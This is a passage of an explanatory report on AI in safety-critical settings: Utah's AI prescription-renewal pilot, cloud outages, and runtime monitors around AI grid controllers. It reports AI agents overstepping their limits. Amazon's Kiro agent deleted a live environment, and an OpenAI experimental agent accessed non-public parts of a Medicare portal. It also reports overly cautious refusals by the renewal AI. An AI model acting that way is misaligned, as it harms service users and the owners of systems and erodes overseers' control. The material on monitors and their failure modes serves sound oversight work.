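Fierce Healthcare reported that the programme was still in phase one after seven months. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the company's reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information instead, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one doctor thought the renewal appropriate.

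The higher figure is biased in the system's favor because second opinions came only after a disagreement, so they could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Interpreting either figure requires knowing how often two doctors differ anyway. Sending a second doctor a random sample of the cases where the first doctor agreed with the system would help show this.

The AI declined to approve the other 28 per cent of requests. Doctors agreed with 69 per cent of those decisions and called the rest overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, said the company could tune the system to approve more requests. That would spare some patients a wait, but the system would probably also approve a few renewals that a doctor should have reviewed. Agreement rates measured before the tuning would no longer describe the system in use.

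In October the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER published company data covering January to September, which Nonalgorithmic summarises. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns after both doctors had disagreed with the AI. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, more than 2 per cent of those were flagged. Flagged renewals do not necessarily harm patients, particularly when a doctor can stop them before they reach the pharmacy, and the company says there have been no adverse events. But the system is supposed to work without that doctor later, and 2 per cent is a high rate for such a system.

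Utah has been more guarded than Doctronic. About three months into the pilot, officials wrote in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident, but that they did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Responding to outside researchers who had found security flaws in a Doctronic chatbot, the office accepted that deliberate misuse could expose weaknesses. It judged, however, that the pilot's safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely and that hard limits prevented the release of controlled drugs.

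Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the health-law scholar Michelle Mello found no plans for an independent evaluation when she examined the programme. The state has since started a review by ten volunteer clinicians. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that in October the state also announced outside evaluators, along with a new set of clinical AI pilots.

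### Blood tests the software cannot see

The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone don't show that a tool is safe for independent use. Suppose a man takes metformin for diabetes, and his kidneys have got worse since his last prescription. A blood test in his clinic's records shows this, but he feels well and nobody has told him. He answers every question honestly, Surescripts lists a valid prescription, and the AI renews it. The reviewing doctor reads the same answers and agrees. The agreement rate is perfect because both decisions were made without the blood test result, much as the waterworks operator saw a perfect chlorine reading because the sensor was dirty.

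Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers who wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." State officials acknowledge this gap in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which lists information that a full patient record may contain but Surescripts does not, including kidney tests, blood pressure readings, a new diagnosis or a recent pregnancy.

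Their defence is that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. About 22 per cent of adults in the state have no primary care provider. For someone who would otherwise run out of blood pressure tablets, an imperfect renewal may well be safer than none. This is a good argument for running a trial, but it doesn't show how the AI compares with ordinary renewals, since little is known about how carefully doctors review those. The memorandum also concedes that a long-term record helps most with chronic disease, which the pilot targets.

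The office decided against making access to records compulsory. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note why if they refuse. One reason it gave for not requiring access was that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the same memorandum's proposal to require current laboratory results for three drugs that reduce clotting and for the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone. The memorandum also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list.

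Medical experts had vetted the list before launch, and these proposals followed public criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. So people found the hazards by reading the list, while the monthly reports had shown nothing serious.

### Who is liable and who can stop it

The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for monitoring its system and preserves a patient's right to sue, but it also removes some of the usual accountability. The licensing division will not discipline a doctor whose only role in a renewal is being the named prescriber. The AI service is exempt from the telehealth rule that providers must keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, although the company promises to log every decision for review. An injured patient may therefore have more trouble getting evidence than the state would.

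Doctronic's terms of service added another obstacle. The state's May memorandum quoted a clause under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and another that limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the first and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* article, published at the end of August, still described terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance for its AI, but Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't decided whether the company bears the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because no one has brought the question to them.

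Either the state's AI office or Doctronic can end the agreement, and so halt the programme, at any time and for any reason, but the doctors on the state's licensing board cannot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter in April (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026) that called for immediate suspension and complained that the board had learned of the system only once it was live. The state refused the next day, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it was following the process as designed, with doctors involved throughout.

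The officials' reply was reasonable for phase one, but it won't apply once phase two begins. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), five AI specialists oversaw the programme, none of them a doctor. The AI office has since set up a joint working group with the medical board, which should help if its members see the data before each change of phase.

### Finding out about harm

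| | MASAI | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Women randomly assigned to double reading | None |
| Main measure | Interval cancers | Agreement with the company's doctors |
| Time to detect harm | Years, but researchers looked for it in everyone | Possibly days, if somebody reports it |
| Who can stop one decision | The radiologist | A reviewing doctor in phase one; later the patient or pharmacist |
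| Who can stop the programme | The researchers and the screening service | The state's AI office or the company |

Harm from a wrong renewal can appear much sooner than a missed cancer does. A patient on a blood thinner might start bleeding within days. But the hospital that treats her may not know that a chatbot renewed the prescription, and Doctronic only has to report harm "of which Participant becomes aware". The people who could act on the harm may therefore never learn of it. The Swedish researchers did learn about missed cancers, though more slowly, because they had planned to collect that data.

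Utah could run a similar comparison by randomly assigning applicants to the AI service or a quick renewal by a doctor, then checking both groups for hospital visits and missed doses. Rare harm would be hard to measure. If 1 in 1,000 renewals by doctors led to serious harm and the AI doubled that rate, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, but Utah had only 2,317 requests in nine months. A smaller trial could measure a more common outcome, such as how often a blood test shows that a renewal was unsafe, and the state could run it while doctors are still checking every case.

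Stopping the use of AI also depends on having people to take the work back. A Swedish region that found too many interval cancers could restore the second reader, unless it had already used the 44 per cent reduction in reading workload to employ fewer radiologists.

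## Cloud outages and AI agents on live systems

Hospitals, banks and utilities run much of their software, including AI, on computers rented from cloud providers. When a provider's systems fail, many customers can lose service at once, and their own staff can do little except wait or switch to a backup. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest provider, had a long outage in October 2025 that involved no AI. Two smaller incidents since then have involved AI agents. These agents are language models that carry out tasks by running commands on real computers, unlike the agents that researchers train to run simulated grids.

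### An empty address record

The October outage hit AWS's most popular region, a group of data centres in northern Virginia (InfoQ, 2025). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use to track their own work. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which converts a name into the numeric addresses of machines. A service like DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and its machines change constantly, so AWS updates the records automatically.

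Two kinds of program shared this job. A Planner monitored the machines and regularly produced a new plan listing the addresses to use. Enactors applied the plans. AWS ran three Enactors independently so that updates would continue if one failed. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one already in use.

On the night of 19 October, one Enactor picked up a plan (call it number 100), checked that it was newer than number 99, and then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile the Planner kept producing plans. A second Enactor quickly applied number 140 everywhere and began deleting plans that were much older. Just then the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote number 140 with number 100, because its earlier check was out of date. The second Enactor then deleted number 100 as obsolete. This removed every address from the record and left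 the system in a state where no Enactor could apply a newer plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

Programmers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. It was a failure of conventional automation. The Planner and the Enactors followed rules engineers had written, and AWS's account does not mention AI. The outage fits Perrow's point that adding safeguards also adds parts, since a single Enactor would have had no other Enactor to conflict with.

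### Twelve hours of consequences

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the address records as the source of the trouble |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the records |
| 5:28 a.m. | Some new virtual servers start again |
| 10:36 a.m. | New servers receive their network settings at normal speed |
| 2:20 p.m. | Most services are back to normal |

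The original fault lasted a little over two and a half hours, and its effects continued for almost twelve more. Engineers found the source in 50 minutes, but they then had to repair some of their internal tools before they could go further.

The worst consequences involved EC2, which rents out virtual servers. A management program has to check in with every physical server every few minutes, and it needs DynamoDB to do so, so the check-ins lapsed during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing and were queued again. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and restarted some of the program's machines. They had inherited a case that the designers had not worked out, as Bainbridge had predicted operators would.

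Automatic health checks then made the outage worse. New servers went into service before their network settings arrived, so they could fail health checks even when nothing was wrong with them. The system removed them, restored them when the next check succeeded, and removed them again. The extra work overloaded the checking system and triggered an automatic failover, which took more working capacity out of service. Engineers turned off the failover at 9:36 a.m., which improved the situation.

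Customers could not file support requests for almost three hours. The support site had moved to another region as planned, and it was designed to bypass a subsystem for account data if requests to that subsystem failed. But the subsystem returned invalid answers, which caused the site to lock out legitimate users. FirstEnergy's computer staff had made a similar assumption in 2003, when they believed an alarm program was working because it was running.

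The outage also affected the public. Callers to companies that used Amazon's call-centre service got busy tones, error messages or silence. Tight coupling explains much of the spread. Looser arrangements helped customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions, because they could still use those copies, although the copies fell out of sync with Virginia. But a second region did not protect everything, because some sign-in functions elsewhere also depended on Virginia.

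AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also promised to limit how much capacity the health checks could remove and to test the recovery of the EC2 management program. AWS could choose such specific remedies because it could reconstruct the order of events in detail.

### The December interruption

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that AI tools had contributed to at least two outages at Amazon, a claim summarised in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. In mid-December 2025, engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the setup in which a live service was running, and customers could not use one system for 13 hours. According to The Stack, a senior Amazon employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let the agent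 resolve an issue without intervention, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration. It argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool, or with a person typing commands.

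Amazon also said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS. But Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes an earlier Amazon statement that attributed the error to the user "in both instances". Both statements can be true if the second incident affected only something outside AWS.

Outsiders can't check much of this. AWS commits to publishing a summary when an event has broad and significant effects on customers, and an interruption to one tool in one region falls well short of that threshold. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that Amazon never released its internal report and that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. The public therefore has only two brief, conflicting accounts of the outage in which an agent reportedly took part, compared with a minute-by-minute account of an outage that didn't involve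 AI.

### Assigning cause when an agent uses a person's permissions

Amazon and its critics disagree less about the events than about which of them to call the cause. Amazon did not deny that its tool was involved. It described the involvement as a coincidence. If the published accounts are right, the interruption needed several things to go wrong together:

- The engineer's role allowed more than it should have.
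- The engineer let the agent act without a person approving each step.
- Nobody required a second engineer's approval, which was the normal practice.
- The agent chose a destructive way to fix the problem.

Changing any one of these would probably have prevented the outage. Amazon blames the faulty role and treats the agent's choice as something a tool may normally do. The employees who spoke to the newspaper blamed the decision to let the agent work alone. Amazon's explanation is convenient for it because it offers Kiro to customers, but the explanation may still be right.

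The permissions link the two explanations. Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools the same permissions. In *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a repost of the *Financial Times* text, Amazon adds that Kiro by default "requests authorisation before taking any action", but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. An access rule designed for an experienced engineer relies partly on her judgement. She may be able to delete a live system but never do it because she knows who depends on it. An agent that inherits her permissions can also delete the system, but may not have that knowledge.

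So Amazon is right that a person could have done the same damage, but this only establishes that the damage was possible. A fairer test would compare how often it happens. If *r*₁ is the rate of such accidents when agents do a certain kind of task and *r*₀ the rate when engineers do it by hand with the same permissions, then the share of the agents' accidents that manual work would have avoided is

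(*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*₁

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that agents wrongly delete a live system in 5 of every 10,000 tasks and engineers in 1 of every 10,000. Engineers doing the same tasks would then have avoided 80 per cent of the agents' deletions, and "user error" would be a poor description of the problem, even though tighter permissions would have prevented every case. If the rates were equal, that share would be zero and Amazon's explanation would be better. Nobody outside Amazon has the real rates, and Amazon could calculate them only if its records distinguish an agent's actions from those of the engineer whose permissions it used.

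Fortune (2026) later reported that an internal Amazon document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were due to discuss it. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it. The reference may have been deleted because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

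After the December interruption, Amazon began requiring peer review for access to live systems. This is a sensible response to either explanation, but The Stack points out that Amazon did not define a "peer" or make clear whether the rule covers access by an agent. If one engineer's agent could approve access for another engineer's agent, the review would be much less useful.

### The Medicare portal

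An agent can also act where nobody has given it permission. On 19 June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) gives the company's account of the task, which was to find out how much the government spends per head on skin medicines in different communities in Victoria. The agent was meant to work from published statistics. When it had difficulty finding them, it gained access to non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for public health insurance.

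The direct harm appears to have been small. The site held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's medical records were involved. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described the information as "not particularly sensitive" in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). He was concerned that the agent had got past a barrier nobody had asked it to pass.

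OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government about the breach. The company had data on the episode from the start, but its security team documented it only by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI had begun the review after a July incident involving another AI company, Hugging Face. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agency's staff saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

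OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but should have given notice much sooner. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

The facts took time to establish. OpenAI said in its email that it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, but its public statement at the end of September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The time needed is a better argument for early notice than for delay, because the agency could have searched its own records while OpenAI searched the company's. The government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September.

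Amazon's explanation of its own incident does not fit this one, because no engineer had a role that allowed access to the inside of the portal. People's decisions still contributed. OpenAI connected an experimental model to the live internet, and the portal had a weakness that Kwon called "not super-sophisticated" to exploit. OpenAI has since added network restrictions and more monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that in November the Australian government accepted a recommendation to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within set deadlines.

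### Records an investigator would need

To determine the cause of any of these incidents, an investigator would need to know what the software could do, what it did, and why.

| Record | AWS outage, October 2025 | Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Medicare portal, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Which programs could overwrite or delete a plan in use | What the engineer's role allowed, who set it up, and what the agent inherited | Which networks the model could reach, and which safeguards were missing |
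| Actions | The time of each check, update and deletion | Every command, marked as the agent's or the engineer's, with any approval | OpenAI's log of the run and the portal's own server logs |
| Reasons | The program code and the plans it compared | The engineer's instruction, the information the agent had, and what it wrote before acting | The assigned task, how the training scored success, and what the model wrote as it worked |

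When an AI agent is involved, its reasons for acting are the hardest thing to recover. Engineers can work out from the code why an Enactor acted, because it will do the same thing again if given the same plans with the same timing. A language model may act differently on a second run. If asked afterwards to explain itself, it generates new text, which may be plausible but wrong. Even what it wrote at the time may be incomplete, so an investigator should compare it with the commands that followed.

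Somebody also has to read the records. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was using about 7,000 processors, at more than $500,000 a day, to search some 50 petabytes of data for such incidents, Information Age reported. Few hospitals or utilities could afford anything similar, but they will have far fewer agents to watch. Alerts for a short list of serious actions, such as deleting a live database, would address much of the risk.

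Permissions are the easiest thing to record properly. An organisation can give each agent its own account, linked to the person who started it, instead of letting it work under an engineer's name. The agent's actions are then logged separately from the engineer's, and in an emergency staff can cancel the agent's access without locking out the engineer who has to repair the damage.

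## Technical limits around an AI controller

Permissions determine which equipment an AI controller can operate, but it can still do damage with that equipment. Engineers can limit the damage without understanding how the controller works, by checking each command before it takes effect. This is a form of bounded autonomy, in which software acts by itself within limits that people set in advance and it cannot change.

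Checking an AI controller's commands is appealing for power grids because it doesn't require details of the controller's software. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) notes that grid operators must ensure reliability but may be unable to verify every new controller for solar panels and batteries, and that manufacturers may not want to share how their software works.

### The Simplex design

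The best-known arrangement of this kind is Simplex. It is an example of runtime assurance, which means checking a system while it runs instead of proving beforehand that it will always behave. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while a system was running. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple fallback that engineers trust, and a monitor that chooses between them. In each control period, which may last milliseconds or minutes:

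1. The AI controller reads the measurements and proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts what would happen if the command took effect.
3. If the system would stay in a safe region, the command goes to the equipment.
4. If it might not, the monitor discards the command and the fallback takes over until the system is well inside the region again.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a program that sorts lists. A fast program that nobody can verify first sorts the list, and it is only allowed to rearrange the items. A short check then tests whether they are in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead, so the final result is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

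Controlling a physical system is harder, because there may be no way to test whether a command is right. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might make the system unstable and accept the rest. This prevents disasters but allows many wasteful or mediocre commands.

The fallback can be much less capable than the AI controller, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose backup flight software uses control laws from the older 747. The fallback must also be protected from corruption by faults in the complex software. FirstEnergy's backup server would not have met that requirement in 2003, because it took over the stalled alarm program along with everything else.

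### A voltage example

The safe region is smaller than the set of permitted states. It contains only those states from which the fallback can keep the system within its limits from then on. Call this region *R*. If *F*(*x*, *u*) is the set of states the system could reach by the end of the next control period, starting from state *x* under command *u* and allowing for prediction error, the monitor accepts *u* only if

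*F*(*x*, *u*) ⊆ *R*

and the system stays within its limits during the period as well. Otherwise it switches to the fallback. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, use a condition of this kind, which guarantees that a system starting in the safe region stays within its limits. The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the system.

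Suppose an AI controls the output of a solar farm on a rural line, where the voltage must stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value. The fallback is a simple rule that cuts the farm's output as the voltage rises. The voltage can climb by 0.005 before the rule takes effect, so the safe region ends at 1.045. The voltage is now 1.030. In the monitor's model, each extra megawatt raises it by 0.010, and the prediction could be off by 0.003.

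The AI proposes adding 1 MW. The monitor predicts a voltage of 1.040, or 1.043 at worst, and accepts the command. If the AI instead proposes 2 MW, the monitor predicts 1.050, or 1.053 at worst. The main prediction is just within the permitted band, but the fallback might not be able to keep the voltage there. The monitor therefore rejects the command, and the fallback leaves the farm's output unchanged. Some solar power goes unused, but nobody has to work out why the AI proposed 2 MW.

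### When the monitor is wrong

Suppose the utility then reroutes the line over a longer path and nobody updates the monitor's model. Each extra megawatt now raises the voltage by 0.025. The AI proposes 1 MW, and the monitor again predicts 1.040 and accepts, but the voltage rises to 1.055.

A missing measurement can have the same result. Beyond the last meter on the line, the voltage on a street full of rooftop solar panels may already be 1.045. Adding 1 MW raises it to 1.055, while the meter shows an apparently safe 1.040. In both cases the monitor's agreement with the AI is weak evidence of safety, because the two rely on the same faulty information about the grid.

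Published test results can hide this weakness. *TwinGridShield* (2026) describes a check that simulates each action a language model proposes for a grid before releasing it. In 500 simulated trials it released no unsafe command, but the researchers judged safety by the same rule and grid model that the check used. Xia (2026) reports in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* that unsafe acceptances rose to 30 per cent when the recorded power-line limits were 20 per cent too high. The trials also left out voltage limits and outdated network records.

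Xia proposes giving the check its own data, independent of the controller's. Before approving an increase in solar output, the check reads customers' electricity meters near the affected equipment and adds the predicted rise to those readings. In simulations with falsified solar data, a check that shared the controller's data approved 95 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 3.1 per cent for the check with independent readings.

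Independent readings correct the starting voltage but not the predicted rise. To detect a wrong prediction, Xia proposes making a quarter or half of the change first. On the rerouted line, the model predicts that adding half a megawatt will raise the voltage by 0.005. If the meters show a rise of 0.0125, the model is wrong, but the voltage is still only 1.0425.

### Filters, rate limits and independent protection

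A safety filter changes an unsafe command as little as possible instead of handing control to a fallback. Many filters use a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter requires that

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive number that engineers choose. For an upper voltage limit of 1.05, *h* could be 1.05 − *V*, which means the voltage *V* may rise no faster than *α*(1.05 − *V*). With *α* at 0.2 per second, it could rise by 0.004 a second when it is at 1.03 but only 0.001 a second at 1.045. The controller is free in the middle of the band and gradually loses that freedom near the edge.

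Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, apply this kind of filter to a grid's frequency. The exact filter would need data from the whole network, so they derive an approximation that each inverter can run using only its local frequency and how fast it is changing. They also calculate how far delays and measurement errors could push the frequency past its limits. Even a correct filter can't keep the frequency within those limits if the inverters have no spare power. They tested the approximation only in simulation.

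Researchers also put filters, often called shields, around agents that learn by trial and error. Computing the safe region exactly is practical only for small systems. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) puts the limit of one standard method at six continuous variables, but a model of a large grid has hundreds. Shields for grids therefore tend to simulate only a short time ahead or use a simplified model, which weakens any guarantee.

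Limits on the size and rate of commands are cruder but can work without a model. Sha's medical example is a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. The patient is the unverified controller, and the pump has to be safe however often she presses the button. A maximum dose per hour provides much of that safety. On a grid, limiting changes to 1 MW every five minutes would give an operator time to notice a bad sequence of commands. But small wrong steps add up, so the total change needs a limit too.

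Independent protection is a separate device, such as a relay, that acts when a limit is crossed, whatever the controller does. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes international guidance that includes placing non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. The protection should also work differently from the controller, because duplicating a component doesn't help against a design fault that both copies share. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) considers this weakness common in learned components. *GURU* (2026) reports that shared software faults are the main concern of this kind in digital nuclear control systems, and that using different designs is the established defence. Protecting a device can still harm the wider grid, as it did when relays spread the Spanish blackout.

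### Recent tests on simulated grids

Several groups tested such limits on power systems in 2026. The tests described here all ran only in simulation. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes the most detailed one, which put two checks around a neural network that adjusts 48 generators. The first limits changes in output and checks line flows and voltages, using the same 0.95 to 1.05 voltage band as the example above. The second predicts the grid's frequency one second ahead. If a command fails either check, standard automatic generation control takes over.

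In the main test, this happened for 0.78 per cent of commands. The neural network had been trained on a version of the grid with reduced inertia, and when Shamseldein restored the original inertia, the rate rose to 99.9 per cent. The grid stayed within its limits, but the AI was contributing almost nothing. Operators could treat a jump in the rejection rate as a warning that conditions no longer resemble the training data.

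The second check treats the whole grid as one large generator, so it cannot detect oscillations between regions, which were part of the trouble in Spain and Portugal. Shamseldein also left tests with corrupted measurements for future work. The AI's advantage is hard to judge too, because the standard controller already kept the main error measure close to zero.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) reports that after a line outage on a small grid, a learned agent survived an average of 50 of 200 steps without a safety shield and 158 with one. On a larger grid, the agent survived all 200 steps without the shield, so the shield could not improve survival in that test. The paper still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures, which is a reason to treat its numbers with caution.

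The controller that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered in the 2026 grid competition includes an optimiser that proposes changes in generation. On its own, the optimiser completed only 70 practice scenarios, mostly because its proposals were infeasible. The full controller, which simulates those proposals before using them, completed 706. It also has other ways to generate actions, so the simulation check can't account for the whole difference.

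### Shadow mode and staged release

Simulated tests can't show how well a controller will work with real sensors and outdated records. The safest next step is shadow mode, in which the controller runs on live data but its commands go only to a log. Engineers can then see how often the monitor would have rejected them. The monitor rejected every command from an early version of Shamseldein's controller. Shadow mode can expose this kind of failure before any commands reach the grid.

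Shadow mode tests an AI's decisions one at a time. If the AI proposes adding another megawatt and the existing controller doesn't add it, the next voltage reading reflects the existing controller's choice. Engineers never see where the AI's own sequence of commands would have led, so they eventually have to let it act to find out.

Utilities can introduce an AI controller in stages. *OptiQU* (2026) describes the laboratory stage of a European-style voltage control project, in which real inverters, batteries and vehicle chargers connect to a simulated grid before any software goes into the field. After that, a utility might let the AI control one line with an operator approving each command, then let it act alone within narrow limits, and widen the limits as evidence accumulates. Each stage needs rules for when to move to the next stage and when to return to the previous one.

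How much to automate depends on the task. Sharma and Pursiainen suggest full automation for balancing a grid within milliseconds, where people are too slow, provided that the design itself ensures safety. They would have a person supervise steady operation and approve each step in restoring service after a failure. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits within which the AI works. Sharma and Pursiainen give reasons for this proposal but do not test it.

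### What the limits cost

Cautious limits reduce the performance gains that justified using AI. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that Simplex can let the AI operate only within the region where engineers can certify the fallback controller as safe. If they can prove only a small region safe, the monitor will reject many harmless commands.

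The loss of performance can be small. Damare and colleagues tested Simplex on a real-time simulation of a microgrid (a small local grid). When they used a deliberately bad controller, the monitor switched to the fallback about three control periods, or nine milliseconds, before the voltage would have crossed its limit. In one set-up, the neural controller brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the fallback. Because the monitor switches so late, users would keep most of that speed advantage.

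Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, simulated a controller that hands over to a conventional optimiser when its own predictions are too uncertain. At one setting, the fallback ran in 75.8 per cent of test episodes and removed 94.0 per cent of the excess penalties for breaking grid limits in critical cases. At a looser setting, it ran in 61.5 per cent of episodes and removed 88.0 per cent of those penalties. A utility that needs the fallback this often should ask whether the AI is worth using. Xia's independent check rejected 22 per cent of safe requests, although all the rejected ones were within 1 per cent of the voltage limit.

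Switching back and forth between the AI and the fallback can itself destabilise a system. Suppose the AI raises the voltage to 1.045 and the fallback lowers it to 1.044. If control then returns to the AI at once, the cycle will repeat. AWS's health checks caused a similar cycle in its servers in October 2025. A common remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning control to the AI than for taking it away, such as waiting until the voltage is below 1.035. Damare and colleagues return control only when the system seems likely to stay safe for several periods. For one inverter design, *Grid-Forming Control with Assignable Voltage Regulation Guarantees and Safety-Critical Current Limiting* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that the filter will switch on only a finite number of times, though that number could be large.

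A further problem with a good AI controller is that its fallback hardly ever runs. The monitor never switched to the fallback in Damare and colleagues' 100 ordinary test runs for each set-up. A real grid could go years without using its fallback, and in that time someone might change a setting or add solar panels that the fallback wasn't designed for. Operators should therefore hand control to the fallback on a regular schedule, at a quiet hour. If the fallback is a person, this also gives them the hands-on practice that Bainbridge recommended.

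### Insulin and sepsis

Medicine rarely has limits as convenient as a voltage band, but automated insulin delivery for people with diabetes comes close. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, and software adjusts an insulin pump. A common target range is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre. Suppose a patient's glucose is 120, and the insulin already in her body will lower it by 30. If the software proposes a dose that would lower it by another 40, to 50, a monitor should reject the dose and pause the pump. A dose that would lower it by only another 10 passes, because her predicted glucose is then 80.

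The calculation has to cover the hours ahead because insulin can't be removed once the pump has delivered it. Pausing the pump is safe only for a while, because a person with type 1 diabetes always needs some insulin. A faulty glucose sensor makes the monitor ineffective, just as a missing voltage reading does.

Sepsis treatment has no comparable safe region. Doctors have no equation that reliably predicts how a particular patient will do with and without antibiotics, and both giving and withholding them are too risky to be an automatic fallback. A hospital can still impose partial limits, such as maximum doses and allergy checks, and Utah allows a chatbot to renew only the medicines on a list. These limits rule out some dangerous actions, but a permitted drug may still be wrong for the patient.

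## Explanations, interfaces and tests of the human check

Where technical limits can't rule out a wrong command or drug, a human reviewer has to catch it, and reviewers miss many such errors. Researchers and designers have proposed a range of remedies, from showing the AI's reasons to planting deliberate errors. They have tested some on written cases but very few in daily work.

### How much a reviewer helps

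Suppose a hospital's AI is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and a person reviews every case. If she catches 80 per cent of the errors, 1 per cent of cases still go wrong. If she comes to rely on the AI and catches only 30 per cent, 3.5 per cent go wrong. The AI's own error rate is still 5 per cent, so a hospital that monitors only the AI would miss the change.

Reviewers also overrule correct outputs. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer corrects and *w* the share of correct outputs she wrongly changes, the share of final decisions that are wrong is

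*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The table assumes that she wrongly changes 2 per cent of correct outputs.

| Share of all cases | Catches 80% of errors | Catches 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that get through | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| Correct outputs wrongly overruled | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Total wrong | 2.9% | 5.4% |

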